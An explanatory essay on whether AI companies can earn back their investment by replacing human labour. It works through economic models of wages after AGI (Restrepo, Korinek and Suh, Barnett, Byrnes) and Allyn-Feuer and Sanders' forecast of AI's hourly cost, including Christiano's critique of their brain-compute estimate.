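For now, four of the five companies that build the data centres are also spending more than they bring in. Their free cash flow was negative in the third quarter, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations. Microsoft was the exception. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that he had a "clear line of sight to attractive financial returns", according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*. He said that businesses were still at an early stage in using inference at scale and that inference already brought in well over half of the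 cloud division's AI revenue.

### Winning the work and keeping the profit

An addressable market is the most a company could sell, not a forecast of what it will sell. Aswath Damodaran, a professor of finance at New York University, said that SpaceX's estimate of its AI market was "reaching the end of what's plausible and pushing beyond". To earn the money now spent on wages, an AI company has to persuade employers to hand over the work and then keep them as customers. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and the company warned investors that many of its largest clients had no long-term contract and could stop spending.

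Competition could also remove the profit even if AI won all the work, because the wage sets only the most a seller can charge, and the actual price depends on the next-best AI. Suppose an hour of AI work costs $2 to produce and replaces an hour of professional work that costs $54. A company with no rivals could charge almost $54, less what the employer spends on checking the work. If a second company offers work of the same quality, the two can undercut each other until the price is close to $2. Employers, and perhaps their own customers, then keep nearly all the savings.

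There are early signs of this. Bloomberg attributes part of OpenAI's recovery in 2026 to aggressive price cuts, and in October OpenAI released a model for routine office work at half the price of two of its other models. Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), considers AI unlikely to be a winner-take-all market. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI, which suggests that its hold on its customers is not secure.

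Prices don't always fall to running cost, though. When chips are scarce, buyers bid against each other and the chips' owners can charge more. Jassy describes demand for Amazon's computing capacity as exceptionally strong. A developer with a clearly better model can also charge more while its lead lasts. Data-centre owners and model developers may therefore fare very differently in the same boom.

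Investors usually reply that they need only a small fraction of the market. Commenting on an earlier report that Anthropic would claim a market of $30 trillion, Nicholas Mugalli of World Trade Securities argued that 5% would be plenty even if the rest were nonsense. He said it would generate cash flows larger than Nvidia's entire market value. His comparison confuses a yearly sum with the price of a whole company, and 5% of $30 trillion is $1.5 trillion in revenue, not cash flow. That revenue would still be more than 18 times Anthropic's October run rate.

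A more careful version of the argument starts from what investors paid. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion required 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion and a gross margin of 40% to 50%. That revenue is only 0.6% to 0.75% of the $60 trillion wage bill. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If the required revenue rose in proportion, it would be roughly $715 billion to $930 billion, or up to 1.6% of the wage bill.

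This is a good answer to the claim that the investment makes sense only if AI takes over most work. It is a much weaker answer to the point about competition, because price cuts shrink the whole market as well as one company's share of it. A small percentage also doesn't show that a target is easy to reach. A new bakery needs only a tiny fraction of the world's food spending to survive, but it may still fail to attract customers.

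A developer might avoid this problem by recovering its investment before rivals caught up. Suppose it had the only general AI for one year, sold the work at half the usual wage and kept a 40% margin. To recover $1 trillion with a 10% return in that year, it would have to take over work for which employers now pay $5.5 trillion, about 9% of the world's wage bill. Employers would have to reorganise extraordinarily quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2026 that AI companies, including his own, had been too ambitious about timelines because society and the economy would adapt more slowly than they had expected.

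## The case that wages will change as machines take over work

If AI took over $5.5 trillion worth of work in a single year, the people who used to do it would look for other jobs, employers would order more of whatever had become cheap, and AI companies would bid against each other for chips. Wages, the amount of work bought and the price of computing capacity (usually called compute) would all change. Some economists therefore doubt that total payroll measures the market for AI, since it reflects prices and quantities in a world where only people can do the work.

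### How much more work people buy when it gets cheaper

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% price cut leads them to buy about 2% more. Suppose the elasticity, *e*, stays the same however far the price falls. If the price drops to a fraction *p* of its old level, then

$$\text{new spending} = \text{old spending} \times p^{\,1-e}$$

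Suppose an occupation's workers earn $100 billion a year in total, and AI then does the same work for a tenth of the price.

| Elasticity | Work bought, compared with before | Spending after the price cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | $32 billion |
| 1 | 10 times as much | $100 billion |
| 2 | 100 times as much | $1,000 billion |

Auditing probably belongs near the top of the table, because a company needs only one set of audited accounts a year and wouldn't buy a second set at half the price. Translation may belong lower down, because customers such as small exporters have unmet demand for it. An AI company that took over the whole occupation could therefore earn a third of the old wage bill or ten times as much.

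Elasticity is unlikely to stay constant over such a large price cut, because buyers eventually have as much as they want. If elasticity were 2 while the price halved and 0.5 for the rest of the cut, spending would first double to $200 billion and then shrink to about $89 billion.

The bottom row can't hold for the whole economy at once, because an elasticity for one occupation takes buyers' incomes and all other prices as given. Buyers in that row spend an extra $900 billion on the cheaper work, and they would otherwise have spent much of that money on other things. If every kind of work became 90% cheaper, buyers would have no more expensive work to switch away from. An elasticity of 2 would also turn the world's $62 trillion wage bill into $620 trillion of spending, more than five times what the world produced in 2025. AI companies could take in that much only if world output had grown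 several times over, which depends on how AI changes production as a whole.

### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages and output in the long run if machines can do every kind of work. He is an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. His definition of AGI is broader than the one used here because it includes physical work done by computer-controlled machines.

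He starts with the ways of getting a piece of work done. If *L* is the amount people do, *Q* is the compute assigned to the job, and *a* is the compute it takes to match one person, then

$$\text{work done} = L + \frac{Q}{a}$$

Before AGI, *a* is infinite for many jobs because no amount of compute would be enough to do them. Restrepo assumes that AGI makes *a* finite for every job and that the world's stock of compute keeps growing. Using machines for some jobs might still waste compute.

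He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more of to keep growing, such as producing food and energy, running logistics or advancing science. Supplementary work is work people value, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. His examples of supplementary work include arts and crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics.

Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people grew food. The output of machines would grow with the supply of compute, but food production would not. Food would therefore become more and more valuable until it was worth using compute to grow it.

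From then on, compute can substitute for people in every bottleneck, and a worker's contribution is worth the compute it saves. If all work is bottleneck work and all workers have the same skills, output is

$$Y = A\,(Q + C \times H)$$

Here *Q* is the economy's total compute, *H* is the number of workers, *A* is the output from one more unit of compute, and *C* is the compute needed to match a worker at the most compute-hungry task that he or she can do. Output is now linear in compute and labour, which means that each adds to it separately. Before AGI they might have multiplied each other, so that compute without people produced nothing. The wage and the labour share follow directly:

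$$\text{wage} = A \times C \qquad\qquad \text{labour share} = \frac{C \times H}{Q + C \times H}$$

The wage equals the opportunity cost of the compute that would replace the worker. It stays constant as *Q* grows, while the labour share falls towards zero. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but its wage stays below *A* × *C*, since otherwise automating the work would be profitable.

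An example shows how labor's share can collapse while wages rise. An economy has 100 workers and two bottlenecks, office work and care work. It takes one unit of compute to match an office worker and four to match a care worker. An hour's output is worth $80 times the square root of (office work × care work). Without compute, 50 people do each job and output is 80 × √(50 × 50) = $4,000, or $40 per worker. The table shows the effect of adding compute if workers can change jobs freely.

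| Units of compute | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Hourly rent of one unit | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,000 | $40 | – | 100% |
| 100 | $8,000 | $40 | $40 | 50% |
| 400 | $16,000 | $80 | $20 | 50% |
| 3,600 | $80,000 | $80 | $20 | 10% |
| 39,600 | $800,000 | $80 | $20 | 1% |

The first 100 units of compute replace office workers, who move to care work. Adding more compute then produces more office work, which makes care work relatively scarcer and raises its wage. Once that wage reaches $80 an hour, it is worth using four units of compute, at $20 each, to do a care worker's job, so the wage stops rising even if more compute is added.

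If workers couldn't change jobs, the 50 care workers would still earn $80 an hour, but the 50 office workers would earn only $20, half their old pay. Even so, total hourly wages would rise from $4,000 to $5,000.

In this model, better software lowers workers' wages when it reduces the compute needed to automate their best job by more than it does for other jobs. If both jobs needed half as much compute, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, so a care worker would still save $80 worth of it. But if only care work changed, and needed two units instead of four, the wage would fall to about $57.

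Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up below their level before AGI. People could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. A competitive economy already arranges its workers to get the most output, so moving them into the zone can't raise the total. They must therefore produce and earn at least as much outside it.

The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land or energy, it would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of both.

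In Restrepo's model, the labour share falls to zero only in the long run, which could take a long time to arrive. He cites estimates of 10^21 FLOP/s for all the world's computers and 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s for one human brain. If a machine needed as much compute as a brain to do a person's work, the world's compute would have to double 12 to 22 times to count for as much in his formula as the world's 3.6 billion workers.

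How automation proceeds also matters to workers. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task gradually and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and software is the obstacle, firms automate a task as soon as a program can do it, and wages can drop suddenly. Wages fall most sharply when the last task is automated, because until then workers earn a premium for being the only ones who can do something the economy badly needs.

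Inequality could grow well before labour's share of income nears zero. Trammell and Ho (2026) warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that capital's share may rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs remain.

### When automation outruns investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages can collapse. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. In their model, the economy needs all the tasks, so plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

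While capital is plentiful, people do only the tasks that machines can't, and they earn more than a comparable unit of capital. This lasts as long as

$$\text{capital per worker} > \frac{\text{share of tasks machines can do}}{1 - \text{share of tasks machines can do}}$$

Once this condition fails, too few tasks remain to keep everyone busy. Some people have to compete with machines, and all wages fall to what a unit of capital earns.

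With ten units of capital per worker, this happens when machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, total wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% as that share goes from 83% to 91%. Decades of rising pay alongside automation are therefore weak evidence that pay will keep rising.

Investment can postpone or prevent the collapse, because more capital per worker raises the left-hand side of the condition. With the parameters from Korinek and Suh's simulations, the outcome depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. If they take over 1% of those tasks each year, wages grow by 2% a year in the long run. At 9%, wages grow by 18% a year, the fastest possible rate. At 15%, wage growth drops to 6%, because investment can't keep up. If machines take over more than 18% a year, wages fall to the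 return on capital and stay there.

These growth rates depend on people always having harder tasks to move on to. If human work has a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save. When Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within five years, wages collapse after about three years. They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse then too, but start to recover around the ninth year, after enough investment has made labour scarce again.

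This result is compatible with Restrepo's proof because the two start from different baselines. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no compute, whereas Korinek and Suh begin with an economy that already has many useful machines. Their starting values imply a wage of about 1.40 units of output, which full automation cuts by 64%, to 0.50. In their model, people would also earn 0.50 if machines could do nothing, so workers lose everything they had gained from working alongside plentiful capital. A zone without AGI wouldn't prevent this loss, because the annual rent on a unit of capital more than triples, from 0.16 to 0.50, and workers there would have to pay it too.

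Korinek and Suh's starting point is the better one for judging whether the current wage bill would last, because today's wages come from an economy with a lot of capital.

Faster technological progress could raise wages in both models. Korinek and Suh find that automated research can restart wage growth after a collapse. In Restrepo's version with automated science, long-run wage growth equals the growth rate of compute divided by a measure of how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grew by 30% a year and that measure were 3, wages would grow by 10% a year and output by 40%, though labour's share of income would still shrink towards zero.

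### Wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett considers a worse outcome in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, where people can't earn enough to eat. Like Restrepo, he includes physical work in AGI. He treats AI as extra labour and uses a standard formula for output, in which *T* is the level of technology, *L* is labour and *K* is capital:

$$Y = T L^{a} K^{b} \qquad\qquad \text{wage} = a\,T L^{a-1} K^{b}$$

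Because *a* is less than 1, more labour means a lower wage unless something else grows. If *a* is 0.6 and AI multiplies the labour supply by ten, the wage falls by 60%. If *b* is 0.4 and capital also grows tenfold, the wage returns to its original level.

Barnett thinks capital might not keep up at first. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would be a huge job. But AI could also help build infrastructure and speed up research, so he thinks wages could hold up or even rise for many years.

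In the long run he expects the limits to be land and energy, which investment can't multiply. Suppose land enters the formula with an exponent of 0.1 and capital's exponent falls to 0.3. Multiplying both labour and capital by 1,000 then halves the wage. Better technology could offset that for a long time, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

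Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and labour became scarcer. Machines that can do all human work remove this floor. Wages could fall to the cost of keeping an AI running, which might be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These figures are his judgement, since the formula doesn't include dates.

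Korinek and Suh reach a similar result when they add a resource in fixed supply. If a tenth of output goes to the owners of that resource, wages peak after about ten years and fall to the return on capital after about 25, even though there are always tasks that only people can do. In each of these models, therefore, a fixed resource can lower wages. The disagreement is over how soon land or energy would run short and whether AI could find substitutes first.

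A common reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, and a person can manage one report or one meal. The person should cook, because the AI gives up ten reports for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only one. But if an hour of the AI's time costs 10 cents, it can produce a meal for one cent, and nobody will pay the person more than that. In *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor likewise argues that comparative advantage almost always holds in theory, but human wages can still go to zero.

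### Byrnes's trilemma

The price of an hour of AI work therefore matters as much as the AI's abilities. Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, argues that ordinary economics gives two contradictory answers about that price. By AGI he means a package of chips, software, electricity and remote-controlled robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including starting companies.

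Historically, as populations have grown, people have found new productive things to do, and labour has kept its value. If AI works the same way, there will always be profitable uses for more of it, and its price will stay high. But when demand for a manufactured product has grown, manufacturers have expanded production and learned to make it more cheaply. If AI follows that pattern, its price will fall, and human wages will fall with it.

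Byrnes thinks both principles could hold at once, but only if the economy grew explosively. When the price of AI was well above its cost, companies would rush to build more, and when the price was low, AI entrepreneurs would rush to find new uses for it. Supply and demand would both keep rising, and the world economy might grow by far more than 100% a year. That contradicts a third principle, that the world economy doesn't grow nearly that fast. According to Byrnes, nobody can consistently believe all three. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), he concludes that the market for AGI has no equilibrium price.

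One reader replied that "high" and "low" may refer to different measures. In the example with two jobs, the rent on a unit of compute stays at $20 as the stock grows from 400 units to 39,600, but it falls from 0.125% of output to 0.0025%. This reading removes the contradiction between the first two principles, though output still has to grow enormously.

In another objection, a critic cited Say's law, the idea that people pay for one product with what they earn from making another, and asked where the extra demand would come from. Byrnes answered that a growing human population both makes more and buys more, and that AIs could do the same by pursuing ambitious projects such as curing cancer. A second critic replied that if companies poured all their money into projects that their investors didn't expect to be profitable, they would cause a financial crash. Unless AIs spend money for purposes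 of their own, demand depends on what their owners want and on who has an income once wages stop. That is a problem for anyone who expects to sell AI labour to the people whose wages it replaces.

The growth rate depends on how quickly machines produce enough output to fund more machines. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, a unit of capital takes two years to produce output worth as much as itself, and the fully automated economy grows by 18% a year, about ten times their business-as-usual rate. With their other parameters unchanged, growth would pass 100% a year only if capital produced its own value in less than about five and a half months.

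Restrepo finds no explosion in growth because output grows no faster than compute when AI does only production work, and at a fixed multiple of compute's growth rate when AI also does science. But he takes the growth of compute as given, so his result doesn't refute Byrnes, whose argument depends on high profits from AI paying for faster chip production.

### The rent on scarce chips

Even if AI eventually becomes cheap, it could be expensive for years while manufacturers build enough chips. Suppose a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, and new software lets it do work for which employers pay $60 an hour. At the old rent, a firm that rented the chip would make $57.50 an hour, less the cost of checking its work. Other firms would then offer $10 an hour for it, then $30. Since manufacturers can't quickly produce millions of new chips, firms would keep bidding until the rent came close to $60, less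 checking and other costs.

Korinek and Suh describe the same process for compute in general. When AI suddenly becomes able to do a large group of tasks, people still do most of them at first because there isn't enough compute. A unit of compute then earns as much as the worker it replaces. As firms add compute, its rent and the wage fall together until machines do all the tasks in the group. Wages then rise again as people concentrate on the remaining tasks, while the rent on compute falls until it earns only the normal return on investment.

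Estimates that multiply today's chip rent by the number of chips an AI worker would need can therefore be far too low, because today's rent reflects a market in which chips can't yet replace human workers. If chips still rent for $2.50 when there is plenty of $60 work to do, that suggests buyers don't yet expect a chip to do the work unaided. Long contracts could hide a rise in rents for a while, because a firm that signed last year still pays last year's rent.

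Revenue depends heavily on the stage the market has reached. A million such chips running all year would do 8.76 billion hours of work. At $60 an hour they would bring in about $526 billion, the same as the wages they replaced. At $2.50 they would bring in $22 billion, and AI companies would have to sell 24 times as many hours to earn the same revenue. At the higher price, most of the revenue would go to the owners of the chips, since a developer renting them would have to pay nearly everything it earned in rent.

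The scarcity of chips also protects some workers, because a chip's rent depends on its most valuable use anywhere in the economy. Restrepo suggests that compute may go to problems such as fusion energy and leave much of today's work to people. If a chip could earn $500 an hour in drug research, nobody would rent it to do a job that pays $60 an hour, and the person doing that job would keep it at least until there were enough chips for both uses.

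## The case that general AI will cost more than people

The cost of an AI worker depends on how many chips it needs and the rent per chip. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, an AI worker that ran on one chip would be cheap, but one that needed a million would cost $2.5 million an hour. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the human brain as a guide and estimated that an AI worker would need between 100,000 and a million chips. They gave a 0.4% probability that by 2043 AI would do nearly all human work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less.

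Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders worked at OpenAI and had a doctorate in applied physics. They expected enormous progress in AI within twenty years but doubted that it could become cheap that soon. They gave AI that met their definition a 41% chance of arriving by 2100.

### The $25 threshold and the ten steps

One illustrative split of the $25 is about $8 each for inference, training and a robot body. In another, a $200,000 robot that lasts 20,000 hours costs $10 an hour, which leaves $15 for computing.

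Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set their threshold high, at $25 an hour, so that their forecast wouldn't depend on a technicality about cost. About 90% of the world's workers earn less than that, though another twenty years of growth could make it a more ordinary wage. Doubling the threshold would make little difference if AI were tens of thousands of times too expensive.

Their forecast multiplies ten probabilities. Each one assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

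| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Driving and walking took decades longer than experts expected |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | Many skills take practice in the real world |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | A brain's worth of computing is very expensive |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | Robots are much worse than human bodies |
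| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | Factories and power plants take years to build |
| Regulation doesn't delay it past 2043 | 70% | Governments may react to fears about jobs and security |
| AI doesn't cause a delay itself | 90% | An early, costly AGI might advise caution |
| War doesn't delay it past 2043 | 70% | China may invade Taiwan, where most AI chips come from |
| A pandemic doesn't delay it past 2043 | 90% | Biotechnology makes engineered diseases easier to create |
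| A depression doesn't delay it past 2043 | 95% | Investment could dry up |

The 40% for learning reflects how long trial and error can take. People take 20 to 30 years to become chemists or lawyers, and much of that time goes on trial and error. A faster computer doesn't always speed this up. An AI chef that baked a hundred soufflés one after another, improving the recipe each time, would need at least as long as a human chef. An AI that appeared in the late 2030s and learned as slowly as a person would therefore miss the deadline.

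### From a brain to an hourly cost

Getting the running cost low enough is the least likely of the ten. In 2023 nobody knew how much computing general AI would need, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from the human brain, the one system that can already do the work. They didn't expect AI to imitate it.

They estimated that a brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. The H100, which was then Nvidia's newest AI chip, could do 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at best, and they counted on about 10^15 of useful work. The lowest rent they found was $4.76 an hour, but they assumed that a very large customer would pay $2.50. If a human-level AI needs *F* FLOP/s, then

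$$\text{cost per hour} = \frac{F}{10^{15}} \times \$2.50$$

A brain's worth of computing would take 100,000 to a million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times the $25 threshold. Training and robots use up part of that $25, leaving $8 for inference, so the cost of computing would have to fall by a factor of 31,000 to 310,000. The paper puts the required gain at at least five or six orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

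They estimated the training cost in two ways. The first estimate was about 10^30 FLOP, the computation needed to run a brain at 10^21 FLOP/s for 30 years. The second started with a figure from Cerebras, a chip company, for training a model with as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the brain has synapses (connections between neurons). They multiplied that figure by 1,000 because real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones, by 10,000 to match the data that reaches a person's brain through the nerves over 30 years, and by 10 because Cerebras had assumed it could leave out most of the connections without loss.

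The result is close to 10^35 FLOP. A thousand of Cerebras's machines running for a year at the quoted speed would do about a fifth of the arithmetic that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give as their starting figure, but a factor of five hardly matters in a range this wide. On H100s at $2.50 an hour, 10^30 FLOP costs about $700 billion, and 10^35 FLOP costs $70 quadrillion, almost 600 times what the world produced in 2025.

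After a 100,000-fold improvement, training would cost between $7 million and $700 billion. Even $700 billion would add only $10 to the price of each hour of work if the model did 70 billion hours. People in a mid-sized profession work hundreds of millions of hours a year in total, so the model would have to serve many professions to reach 70 billion.

### What better chips could contribute

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to supply only one or two of the five orders of magnitude. Between Nvidia's A100, from about 2020, and its H100, from about 2023, the arithmetic a dollar could buy rose by a factor of 2.1, or roughly 27% a year, close to the 26% a year that Epoch AI found for graphics chips between 2006 and 2021. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders projected the trend forward 15 years, which gave a 38-fold improvement, and left the five years after that for factories to produce the new chips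 in bulk.

They thought even that might be optimistic. The H100 systems cost 1.5 times as much as their predecessors. They did 3.2 times as much arithmetic because they had about 50% more transistors, ran about 40% faster and did about 50% more operations per transistor in each clock cycle. TSMC, which makes the leading AI chips, forecast that its next two generations would fit 30% and then just over 10% more transistors into the same area, after gains of 74% to 88% in earlier ones. Clock speeds have stayed between one and five billion cycles a second since the mid-2000s because faster chips run too hot. Better chip design had the most room for improvement, but another 15 years at the recent pace would yield only about a sevenfold gain.

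Electricity is a separate obstacle. An H100 with its cooling and supporting equipment draws about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs ten cents an hour at a low commercial rate. An AI at the upper brain estimate would need a million H100s, so its electricity would cost $100,000 an hour, far too much even if the chips were free. A hundred million such AIs would draw about as much power as the Earth receives from the sun.

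Nearly all the remaining improvement therefore has to come from software that needs far less computing than a brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were more than 99% sure that if AI became as cheap as people by 2043, this would be the reason. They saw several ways software could need less computing. An AI in a call centre doesn't need a sense of smell or athletic reflexes, ordinary code can do arithmetic with a few thousand transistors, and a language model starts from words instead of raw sights and sounds. But evolution spent a very long time making brains efficient, and the first version of a technology is usually inefficient.

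They dealt with this uncertainty by giving a 10% probability to each of ten levels of computing, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less up to 10^25 or more. They then combined these probabilities with their hardware forecast, which gave a 50% chance of a tenfold improvement, 40% of a hundredfold one, 8% of something better and 2% of no improvement.

| Computing needed, FLOP/s | Hardware gain that brings the cost below $25 | Chance of at least that gain |
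|---|---|---|
| 10^16 or less | 10-fold | 98% |
| 10^17 | 100-fold | 48% |
| 10^18 | 1,000-fold | 8% |
| 10^19 | 10,000-fold | 2% |
| 10^20 or more (six levels) | more than they considered | 0% |

The average over all ten levels is 15.6%, which they round to 16%. The steps in this grid are so coarse that several combinations cost exactly $25, such as 10^17 FLOP/s with a tenfold hardware gain. They count these combinations as too expensive, which is reasonable if the $25 also has to cover training and robots. Counting them as successes would raise the probability to about 26%.

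### How much computing a brain does

Other researchers have estimated the brain's computing power to be far lower. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines assumes 10^15 synapses, each firing about once a second, and counts one FLOP per firing. That makes 10^15 FLOP/s, which she raises tenfold to allow for error. Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy uses four methods, based on the brain's anatomy, the tasks particular regions perform, the brain's energy use and the information that travels through it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give his final range as about 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s.

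The same formula turns these estimates into very different prices.

| Estimate of the brain's computing | H100 chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s (Cotra's starting point, bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 1 | $2.50 |
| 10^16 FLOP/s (Cotra, with her allowance) | 10 | $25 |
| 10^20 FLOP/s (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, lower) | 100,000 | $250,000 |
| 10^21 FLOP/s (their upper figure, top of Carlsmith's range) | 1,000,000 | $2,500,000 |

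The difference comes from two disagreements about neurons. One is over how complicated they are. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a synapse contains hundreds of proteins, which they think would be unnecessary if it only multiplied by a number. They also cite a 2021 experiment in which Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the behaviour of a common type of neuron. This adds three orders of magnitude to Cotra's estimate.

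The other disagreement is over how often neurons compute. Cotra counts arithmetic only when a synapse fires, about once a second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that a neuron also has to compute when not to fire. They compare counting only the firings to measuring the size of a computer file by counting only its ones. Since a neuron can fire about 100 times a second, they raise the estimate by another factor of about 100.

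Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called this the part of the forecast he was most sceptical of. Besides computing, synapses have to grow, repair themselves and survive, so their proteins may have nothing to do with arithmetic. He also couldn't see what a neuron would do with so much internal computation when it sends so little information to other neurons. He thought even odds would be more appropriate than the confidence expressed in the forecast.

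He also checked the estimate against physics. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, known as the Landauer limit. If each FLOP erases 16 bits, a brain doing 10^20 FLOP/s needs at least 5 watts, and one doing 10^21 needs at least 48 watts, more than the whole brain uses. Sanders replied that a calculation doesn't have to erase that much. A computer that multiplies two numbers and keeps one of them alongside the answer may have lost no information. The Landauer limit therefore makes 10^21 FLOP/s doubtful but doesn't rule it out.

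Existing software is a better test of the estimate that a brain does 10^20 FLOP/s. If the estimate is right, matching the human visual system should take millions of times more computing than anyone had used by 2023, yet computers could already match people on a range of visual tasks. Christiano made the same point about self-driving cars. If driving uses even 1% of a brain, the estimate implies that it takes 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s, but he thought the cars ran on about 10^14.

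Sanders called this an excellent argument but didn't think it refuted the method. Their range for AI extends four or more orders of magnitude either side of the brain's computing power. A similar range for driving would run from 10^14 to 10^23, which just includes the cars' computers. He added that the cars of 2023 still struggled with heavy snow, unmapped roads and firefighters waving them past an accident, and that matching people at these tasks could take far more computing. If self-driving cars could quickly adapt to new areas by 2030 and spread across all countries, he would take that as strong evidence that AGI was closer than he had thought. Even so, a method that allows for nine orders of magnitude is hard to prove wrong and, for the same reason, of little use for estimating price.

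He was also willing to lower the brain estimate somewhat, because a neuron's maximum firing rate overstates the information it carries and a smaller artificial network might have done as well as the one with 1,000 units. He calculated that cutting the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. Lowering the estimate to Cotra's figures, with the same spread of uncertainty, raises the 16% to about 66%.

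### What happens when the steps change

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten numbers below 1 usually gives a very small number. In an online discussion after they published the forecast, some readers argued that the steps are correlated. They said rapid progress in AI would make cheap inference, good robots and new chip factories all more likely, so multiplying separate probabilities would give too low a total.

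The authors reply that their probabilities are conditional. They put growth in chip production at 46% only because they assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and would otherwise have put it much lower. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct however strongly the events are related, but they are hard to estimate because it takes some effort to picture a world where nine things have already gone well. One reader noted that if chip production had grown enormously, the world would depend less on Taiwan, so a war there would do less damage. Sanders accepted that their estimate for war might be based too closely on present conditions.

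Christiano objected that many of the steps aren't strictly necessary. A war or a shortage of robots makes AGI harder to build, but good luck elsewhere can make up for it. He compared this to asking whether the sum of five random numbers will be above average. Someone who thought all five had to be above average would answer 1 in 32, but the right answer is 1 in 2. Sanders replied that their figures already allow for this, since they count only wars and depressions bad enough to delay AGI past 2043. That answers the objection for the disasters but not for all the other steps. Good software can compensate for mediocre chips within the cost step, but the overall calculation doesn't allow for exceptionally good software compensating for mediocre robots.

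Another reader pointed out that the list includes surprises that slow AI down but none that speed it up. He suggested adding an international race, a scientific breakthrough by an early and expensive AGI, and an investment boom. If each had a 5% chance of putting AGI back on schedule, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 14%, and at 1% each it would still be around 3%. Sanders agreed that including such events gives much higher numbers and called it very reasonable to do so. The 5% was only an illustration, but even events with a 1% chance are too likely to leave out of a forecast as low as 0.4%.

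Another objection was that AI can be dangerous without being cheap, and the contest's organisers cared most about danger. The need for robots is also open to question, since an AI could hire people to do physical work. Sanders replied that it would be silly to call all human work automated if the chief executive were an AGI and everyone else still had to go to work. But general AI as defined here doesn't require robots.

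The table shows how much these choices matter. Each of the last three rows removes one more step and leaves the other probabilities unchanged.

| Version of the forecast | Cost step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 16% | 0.4% |
| A cost of exactly $25 counts as success | 26% | 0.6% |
| Brain estimate lowered to Cotra's figures | 66% | 1.6% |
| Cost step removed | – | 2.5% |
| Robots removed as well | – | 4.2% |
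| Growth in chip and power production removed as well | – | 9.0% |

Cost is the largest obstacle on the list, but someone certain that AI would be cheap who accepted the other nine numbers would still arrive at only 2.5%. Most of the pessimism in the headline figure therefore comes from doubts about algorithms, learning, robots, factories and politics rather than price.

### An estimate that starts from language models

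The computer scientist Boaz made a much lower estimate in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* in 2022. He saw no reason why a model parameter should provide as much ability as a brain synapse, so he started from the size of existing language models. He guessed that a model with 10 to 100 trillion parameters might be able to do a wide range of remote jobs.

Boaz estimated that a dollar would buy about 10,000/*X* tokens from a model with *X* trillion parameters. People speak about 200 tokens a minute, or roughly 10,000 an hour, so a model that only had to talk would cost about $*X* an hour. But a worker also has to think, and a model may have to produce 10 to 100 answers to choose a good one. Boaz therefore allowed for 100,000 to a million tokens an hour, at a cost of $10*X* to $100*X*. That is $100 to $1,000 an hour for a model with 10 trillion parameters, and ten times as much for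 one with 100 trillion.

Training costs rise faster, because a model ten times the size also needs about ten times the data, so training it takes about 100 times as much computing. He put the cost of training at $50 billion for a model with 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for one with 100 trillion.

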